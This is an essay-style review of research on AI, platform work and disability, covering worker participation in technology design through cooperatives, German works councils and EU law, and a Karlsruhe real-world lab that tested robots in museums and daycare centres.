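The EU adopted its Platform Work Directive in October 2024. If the facts show that a platform company directs and controls someone's work, the law must presume that the person is an employee unless the company proves otherwise. National law and collective agreements, read in light of EU case law, determine what counts as direction and control. This presumption may do little for people like Workers 1 and 2, who set their own rates and choose their clients.

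Many of the Directive's rules on algorithmic management also protect self-employed platform workers. Companies must tell workers which automated systems monitor them and which main factors affect decisions. A human must make any decision to suspend or close an account, and workers can demand an explanation and a review. Workers also gain a right to take their data with them, including ratings and reviews, and companies must give them a way to contact one another privately. But the Directive doesn't require rival platforms to give imported ratings any weight, and self-employed workers get only a limited say in writing the rules. For full control, workers would need something like CoopCycle, a platform owned by its workers.

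Member states had until 2 December 2026 to turn the Directive into national law. Germany had not passed an implementing law by the end of 2025, but its Federal Labour Court had already ruled in December 2020 that a man who checked product displays in shops and petrol stations for a platform was an employee. He could refuse any job, but the platform's level system rewarded people who kept accepting them, and the court counted this incentive as a form of control.

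### Assistive technology and employment

A loss of autonomy is harder to spot with assistive technology, which is meant to serve its user, than with ratings and rankings, which serve the platform company and its clients. Nierling studied assistive technology before generative AI, with Maria João Maia, Leonhard Hennen, Gregor Wolbring and six colleagues from other institutes, in the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Assistive technologies for people with disabilities* (2018). The study covered blindness, deafness and autism, using an online survey and 14 expert interviews in 2016. About 150 disability organizations were asked to pass on the survey, so it probably reached well-connected people more easily than isolated ones.

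The study distinguished two meanings of independence. One is doing things on one's own, as when a blind accountant uses a screen reader to go through a spreadsheet. The other is being in control, as when someone decides what a human assistant should do and when. A device can help people do more on their own without giving them more control, for example if an insurer chooses it and the user has no alternative.

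Nierling and her co-authors inferred that assistive technology had not considerably helped disabled people into jobs. They cited a 1906 US publication in which at least 20% of blind people and nearly 40% of deaf people had paid work. In July 2016, 18% of disabled Americans were employed, against 66% of other Americans. These figures don't support the inference, because the 2016 group includes people with every kind of disability and many who are past retirement age.

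The experts said that employers often doubted disabled people could do the work, or didn't know whom to ask about adapting a workplace. They also said that standard job interviews put autistic applicants at a disadvantage, and that a practical test of skills or a quiet room could help more than a device. People without a job couldn't afford the device they needed to get one. By contrast, a manager at the Spanish business group ILUNION estimated that 35% of its roughly 32,000 employees had disabilities. ILUNION belongs to an organization for blind people, so its example shows what a committed employer can do but is weak evidence about ordinary employers.

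Ordinary technology could matter as much to disabled people as special devices. The telephone shut deaf people out of many conversations because they couldn't lip-read over it. Email later removed part of that barrier. The European Parliamentary Research Service's summary of the study cites email as one reason people with hearing impairments often do better in the labour market than blind or autistic people. Homeworking may have had a similar effect. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, the share of disabled Americans in work rose from 19.3% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2024, although a strong labour market also helped.

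### The enabling dilemma of AI

In the 2025 conference paper *Enabling Dilemma of AI for Disabled Individuals*, Naraghi, Nierling and Wölfel define autonomy as the capacity to decide, plan and act towards one's own goals. They analysed 48 online documents about inclusive AI from disability organizations, news media, companies, public bodies and independent authors. They argue that AI can both increase and reduce this capacity.

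One is intersectional discrimination, in which several disadvantages combine to create a new one. A speech interface might work for people with slurred speech or people with a foreign accent, but fail for someone with both. Naraghi and colleagues propose "intersectional debiasing", correcting a model for such combinations during or after training. They acknowledge that data are scarce. If 1% of the speakers in a training set have slurred speech and 5% have a certain accent, only about one in 2,000 will have both, assuming the two are unrelated.

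The other reason is what they call relative autonomy. Everyone else uses AI too, and expectations rise with what the majority can do. In an invented example, a blind insurance clerk handles six claims an hour, and her colleagues average ten. Her employer requires at least half the colleagues' average, so she meets the minimum of five. Then the company introduces an AI assistant that reads scanned forms aloud and drafts replies. She now handles nine claims an hour and no longer has to ask anyone to read a form to her. But her colleagues now average twenty, so the minimum rises to ten and she falls below it. The assistant gives her more control over how she works, but she has less control over whether she keeps her job, because that also depends on how much the assistant helps her colleagues.

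Naraghi and colleagues go further and suggest that calling AI an enabler may be misleading if it merely preserves the gap between disabled and non-disabled people. This seems too strong. Someone who can read her own post for the first time has gained something, however much her neighbours have gained. Their gains harm her only when they raise a standard she has to meet, such as the clerk's quota, which an employer can change.

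The evidence shows how people write about AI and disability more than how disabled people experience it. One researcher coded all the documents, and the team interviewed no users. Many of the texts assumed that readers could afford the tools and knew how to use them. That is a useful finding about the public debate, but it can't establish how often AI reduces anyone's autonomy. *AI and disabled people's independent living* also maps barriers and enablers, but it draws them from a literature review. The dated documents in the 2025 paper run from 2019 to 2024, before AI agents could do long stretches of office work, so both the help and the rise in expectations are probably greater now.

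A study of the clerk's situation would have to follow disabled employees before and after their firm introduced AI, and record their targets and output. It should also record who set the targets. Where a German workplace has at least five severely disabled employees, they can elect a representative whom the employer must consult before making decisions that affect them, but a disabled freelancer on Upwork has no such representative.

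## How workers and the public take part in designing technology

Consultation is the weakest of four degrees of participation. Suppose a parcel company wants to buy AI software that plans its drivers' shifts and routes. If it consults the drivers, it listens to their comments and then decides alone. If they contribute expertise, they help set up the software, for example by explaining which streets are jammed when school ends. If they have a legal right of co-determination, their elected works council can withhold consent until both sides agree or a conciliation board decides. If the drivers own the firm, they vote on whether to buy the software, and they keep the savings.

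Nierling has studied the upper end of this scale with two ITAS colleagues, Philipp Frey and Felix Gnisa. In *Demokratische Technikgestaltung in der Arbeitswelt* ("Democratic technology design in the world of work"; Frey, Gnisa and Nierling 2024), they asked what ordinary firms could learn from cooperatives and from workforces that fought plant closures. They drew on 30 interviews with employee representatives, developers, managers and employees at various skill levels. The Hans Böckler Foundation, which is linked to the German unions, funded the work. The article is about digital change in general, and none of its four cases centres on AI.

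The article defines democracy at work as binding and equal involvement in every decision that affects employees. Consultation and expertise alone don't meet this standard. The article openly favours more democracy, so it sides with work that declares its values in the debate about neutrality in technology assessment.

### Plans from threatened factories

In the 1970s, cuts in military spending threatened the arms business of the British company Lucas Aerospace, and management planned to close sites. Activists from different unions, sites and departments had formed a joint committee, the Combine. It sent questionnaires to the staff and held meetings at every site. Teams of engineers and production workers then identified 150 products that the factories could make instead, including heat pumps, wind turbines and hybrid engines. They produced drawings, market analyses and even prototypes for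 some of these.

The Combine kept most of the plan secret and published only examples, so that management couldn't pick out the ideas it liked and ignore the rest. The company never carried out the plan as a whole. Frey and colleagues say this was partly because the Labour government did not give the Combine enough support. But workers at individual sites repeatedly prevented closures by pointing to the plan and mobilizing their colleagues.

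Workers in Florence occupied a car-parts plant, formerly owned by the British group GKN, after management announced that it would close. The plant had no development department, so they drew up their production plan with academics. It covered bus parts and, more ambitiously, solar cells or hydrogen electrolysers. Unlike the Combine, they published everything, to win supporters and put pressure on the new owner. They have since founded a cooperative, but they had not restarted the factory by the end of 2025.

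Both workforces contributed expertise that management had not asked for and did not have to use. Their limited power came from organization and publicity. Both also needed public investment, and Frey and colleagues suggest that the workers stressed socially useful products partly to attract it. That makes the plans harder to copy in a firm whose products have no obvious case for public funding.

### Firms that their workers own

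Mondragón, founded in 1956, is a federation of about 100 cooperatives in the Basque Country with its own university and research centres. Its members make car parts and machines, develop software and run shops. The workers own the cooperatives and vote on large investments at an annual assembly. Every four years they also vote on an innovation plan that sets the long-term technological direction. Workers in one cooperative approved a move into components for electric cars, the production processes this required and a new factory.

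Workers in the cooperatives have less influence on the shop floor. Engineers and other technical staff are responsible for introducing machines, and cooperatives still use time studies to set the pace of work on them. Ordinary workers contribute expertise through project teams. When one cooperative built a plant for low-pressure casting, production workers used their experience of earlier melts to develop new crucibles and new ways of preparing the aluminium.

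Frey and colleagues acknowledge that conventional companies also use such teams, but at Mondragón the workers can reject the result. They elect a council that appoints the top managers and must confirm their main decisions, and the assembly must approve the innovation plan. Managers told the researchers that they had to work with the employees' representatives to write a plan that would pass. Worker ownership thus gives managers a reason to listen to workers early, even though most workers never design a machine.

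CoopCycle is a federation of about 70 bicycle-courier cooperatives that share a software platform maintained by a development team in Paris. The cooperatives chose not to use algorithmic management, so a human dispatcher assigns orders through a messenger or walkie-talkie app. Couriers can object to a long route, propose another, or mention that they like hills or know a district well. The freelancers on Upwork, by contrast, could not negotiate over the ranking that determined who saw their profiles.

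This way of working costs more. Conventional platforms handle far more orders, and the cooperatives couldn't compete with them on restaurant meals, so most cooperatives in the study moved to pre-booked deliveries of groceries, medical goods or spare parts. They no longer needed couriers waiting for the next order, so they could plan shifts and give couriers a whole tour at the start. The Paris team then added functions that let couriers see the day's route and choose the order of some stops.

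I find this the most useful case because it shows that the choice of business largely determines which software is workable. A cooperative that had kept promising hot meals within half an hour would have found it much harder to do without automatic dispatch. The conditions were favourable, though, because a courier firm needs little capital and fairly simple technology. Even so, the smallest cooperatives were rarely viable.

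### Do the lessons carry over to ordinary firms?

Frey and colleagues draw three lessons for co-determination. Works councils should collect employees' knowledge systematically, because few companies have their own digital strategy. They should also develop alternative plans, using methods such as scenario workshops, supported by paid time and a binding company agreement. Employees should gain more influence over investment and business models, including through their seats on supervisory boards, which oversee management in larger German companies.

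The first lesson is the riskiest for workers. Suppose ten insurance clerks know how to correct an AI system's typical mistakes, and writing this down would let seven people do the work. At Mondragón, the clerks would share in the gain as owners, and other cooperatives could take in the three no longer needed. In an ordinary company, the clerks would be wise to get a job guarantee before writing anything down. Frey and colleagues propose roughly this exchange of employees' knowledge for agreements on jobs and investment.

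The plant closures are a poor guide to profitable firms, where a new system may help some employees and hurt others. A common threat unites workers who are about to lose their jobs, and they have little to lose by sharing ideas. The researchers also chose the four cases because they were promising pioneers, and didn't compare them with similar firms that tried the same thing and failed. Readers can learn from the thirty interviews how the arrangements work, but not how often they would succeed elsewhere.

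There is better evidence on the third lesson. Until 1994, newly founded German stock corporations had to give workers a third of their board seats. The economists Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining used the reform that ended this requirement to compare firms founded shortly before and after it. They found that worker representation raised investment and reduced outsourcing but did not raise wages. This counts against the fear that giving workers a say deters investment. It also suggests that a minority of seats doesn't change the balance of power very much.

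In a later article without Nierling, Frey, Gnisa and Puccini (2026, *Arbeit, Technik, reflexive Emanzipation*) set out the limits of democratic design. They argue that self-organized work can raise costs and so make necessary goods more expensive, a problem for any economy that needs some efficiency. More autonomy can also lead people to push themselves harder. Even Mondragón's cooperatives keep monotonous jobs with tight time limits, and they readily automate. The three conclude that democracy at work can't abolish drudgery but can let people decide together how to share it.

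They also describe the usual limits of German co-determination. A works council can bargain over matters such as health protection and performance monitoring, but it can't make investment decisions and usually has to deal with the consequences of management's choices. In the car industry, however, some works councils have run innovation funds with which employees developed their own products.

The fashion chain H&M is the best example from an ordinary firm. *Digitalisierung in deiner Hand*, a presentation about the company's digitalization agreement, criticizes how employees are usually left out of the dialogue that technology development always involves. The agreement itself, *Digitalisierungstarifvertrag H & M Hennes & Mauritz* (2023), runs from October 2022 to September 2025 and covers all of the company's German sites. According to the 2026 article by Frey and colleagues, works councils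 share in decisions on every new technology in the shops, and employees help design the systems while they are still prototypes. New technology must extend the skilled core of the job. Self-checkouts, for example, are supposed to take over stressful till work and leave employees more time to advise customers.

H&M employees have co-determination over the tools, but they are only consulted on business strategy, such as how to connect the shops with online sales, through an advisory board where the union has half the seats. The union won even this through industrial action, which many workforces could not sustain.

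ITAS's page for the Böckler project, *Visions and best practices for the digital transformation*, lists Frey as the project's leader and Nierling, Gnisa and Arjita Mital as the team. Gnisa alone wrote the 2025 article on platform cooperatives. The page also lists a 2026 portrait of the H&M agreement without authors, so it doesn't show whether Nierling was an author.

Fewer than half of private-sector employees in Germany work in an establishment with a works council to apply the lessons, and *Mitbestimmung* (2026), the Böckler Foundation's magazine, describes a "creeping erosion" in the coverage of both works councils and collective agreements. Unions also bargain differently over digitalization from one industry to another (*Tarifpolitik zu Digitalisierung*, 2024), so an agreement like H&M's may not spread far beyond retail.

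### AI systems from outside suppliers

Mondragón's workers could change a crucible because their own firm was designing the plant, and CoopCycle has its own programmers. The parcel company in the opening example, however, buys its software from a supplier. Its works council can influence how the company uses the system but has little access to the model, which the supplier may change with the next update.

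German law gives the council several rights along the way.

| The parcel company's step | The works council's right | What stays with the company |
|---|---|---|
| It plans to use AI | Information and consultation in good time | Whether to go ahead |
| It introduces software that sets shift times or could monitor drivers | Co-determination, with a conciliation board if they disagree | Which parcels to carry, and at what price |
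| It uses AI to draw up guidelines for hiring, transfers or dismissals | Consent to the guidelines | Whether to have guidelines at all, in workplaces of up to 500 people |
| It changes its working methods fundamentally | Negotiation, and a compensation plan that the council can enforce | The change itself |

A 2021 reform explicitly added AI to the rules on planning and guidelines. It also made it easier for a council that has to assess an AI system to bring in an expert at the employer's expense. Such help matters with complex software, although the council and the employer still have to agree on the expert and the fee.

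Works councils' strongest right is the one over monitoring, because courts apply it to any system capable of monitoring employees, whatever the employer intends. But it depends on the employer having access to the data. In January 2024 the Hamburg labour court rejected a works council's attempt to stop the use of ChatGPT, because employees used it through their own accounts and the employer could not see what they did there. The right may therefore not cover a chatbot that changes a job considerably but records nothing for the employer.

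When a company buys a system, a right to reopen the agreement is probably the most valuable thing to negotiate. The parcel company's council could accept the software on condition that drivers may refuse a route, that managers don't see individual rankings, and that both sides test every major update before it goes live. A single depot can't demand much of a large software company, but several firms or works councils buying together might be able to, much as CoopCycle's small cooperatives share one development team. This would partly achieve the stronger co-determination proposed in the 2017 TAB report.

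The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds duties for employers but gives employees little new power. Since February 2025 it has banned systems that infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Its high-risk category includes many systems that select applicants, decide on promotion or dismissal, evaluate performance, or allocate tasks according to a person's behaviour or traits. Before using such a system at work, an employer must inform the affected workers and their representatives. The employer must also assign competent people to oversee the system. A person seriously affected by a decision can demand an explanation.

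The Act set August 2026 as the start date for these high-risk rules. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

A duty to inform ranks below even consultation on the scale of participation. The Act leaves room for national laws that protect workers better, so in Germany the works council remains the main way for workers to have a say. The high-risk rules don't apply to a general writing assistant merely because it speeds up work or makes some staff unnecessary.

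### Humanoid robots in Karlsruhe

People outside the workplace have no works council, and they usually encounter a technology only after it is finished. Real-world labs are meant to involve them earlier, by having scientists and the public test a technology together in everyday surroundings. KIT (2020) announced one called "Robotic Artificial Intelligence", with €800,000 from the state of Baden-Württemberg. It ran from 2021 to 2025 under the roboticist Tamim Asfour. According to ITAS's *Real-world Lab “Robotic Artificial Intelligence”*, Nierling led the institute's part until 2024, when Nora Weinberger took over. The planned settings included daycare centres, schools, a museum, a library and a hospital.

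In 2022, 344 visitors to a museum in Karlsruhe took part in a survey while Pepper, a humanoid robot, was on display. *Real-world Lab “Robotic Artificial Intelligence”*, a poster from that year by Nierling, Maia and colleagues, presented first results on statements such as that robots will make life easier, or that they can cause problems in human relationships. *Trust “in the field”*, by Weinberger, Gerling and colleagues, reported in 2024 that robots led children in a kindergarten through language games and physical exercises.

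*Public Perspectives on Robot Intervention* (Mital, Gnisa and colleagues, 2026) describes a public exhibit that the ITAS team ran without Nierling. Passers-by decided what a robot should do in four situations and wrote down their thoughts, producing 65 notes. Many wanted the robot to immediately stop a child from running into traffic. They were more hesitant about a playground fight, and several rejected the idea that a robot should choose which hospital patient to treat first. Visitors didn't use the colour-coded notes consistently, so the team couldn't count the votes. The team also collected no data on who the visitors were, and their choices had no real consequences.

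The most detailed evidence on robots in a workplace comes from *Long-Term Integration of a Robot in an Inclusive Daycare* (Rixen, Gerling and Bruno, 2026), a study by KIT researchers who had also written about the lab. Rixen helped out as a carer one day a week for a year at a daycare centre for disabled and non-disabled children. For the last 14 of those days he brought NAO, a small robot that spoke a sentence when a child showed it a picture card. The robot was meant to give children who don't speak a way to express what they wanted.

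Some children used the robot that way, but many of the disabled children did not. Others invented their own games or made the robot a princess. One child who had been told they couldn't use the gymnasium that day argued that NAO wanted to go there too. The robot distracted children who were supposed to wait quietly for lunch, so a carer carried it into the next room. Later the staff found uses for it, such as having it wish everyone a good meal. The researchers concluded that such robots may sometimes add to carers' workload, and staff shortages and turnover made this worse.

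The carers could put the robot away, which in practice gave them more power than the museum visitors had. Most of the public participation was consultation, though people who knew the setting well also contributed some expertise.

In their 2022 poster, Nierling's team described a tension between the path of the technology and the needs of institutions, organizations and individuals, and called the research demanding and slow. In May 2023 Nierling and ten colleagues, including Asfour, gave a talk in Graz entitled "Holding the Tension between Technological Pathways and Societal Needs". The engineers wanted to learn how well their robots worked outside the laboratory, while a daycare centre might have preferred another carer.

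*Robotics/AI in society*, slides from an ITAS workshop (Maia, Nierling and colleagues, 2022), gives the lab's transformation goal as "Sharing life with robots", which from the start settled part of the question that the public was supposed to discuss. ITAS also expected closer contact to reduce people's reticence, but that reticence may come from knowing the job as well as from ignorance.

*Technology-Centric Real-World Labs*, a 2023 position paper that Nierling wrote with Gerling, Vinel and others, set a better standard by arguing that such labs must accept that people may reject a technology or prefer a solution without one, and that informed rejection counts as success. It also called for participants to help define projects from the start. Both are hard when the funding is for a robotics lab, because people can turn down the robot but can't spend the money on something else. A fairer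 test would offer a daycare centre the choice between a robot and extra staff hours worth the same amount.
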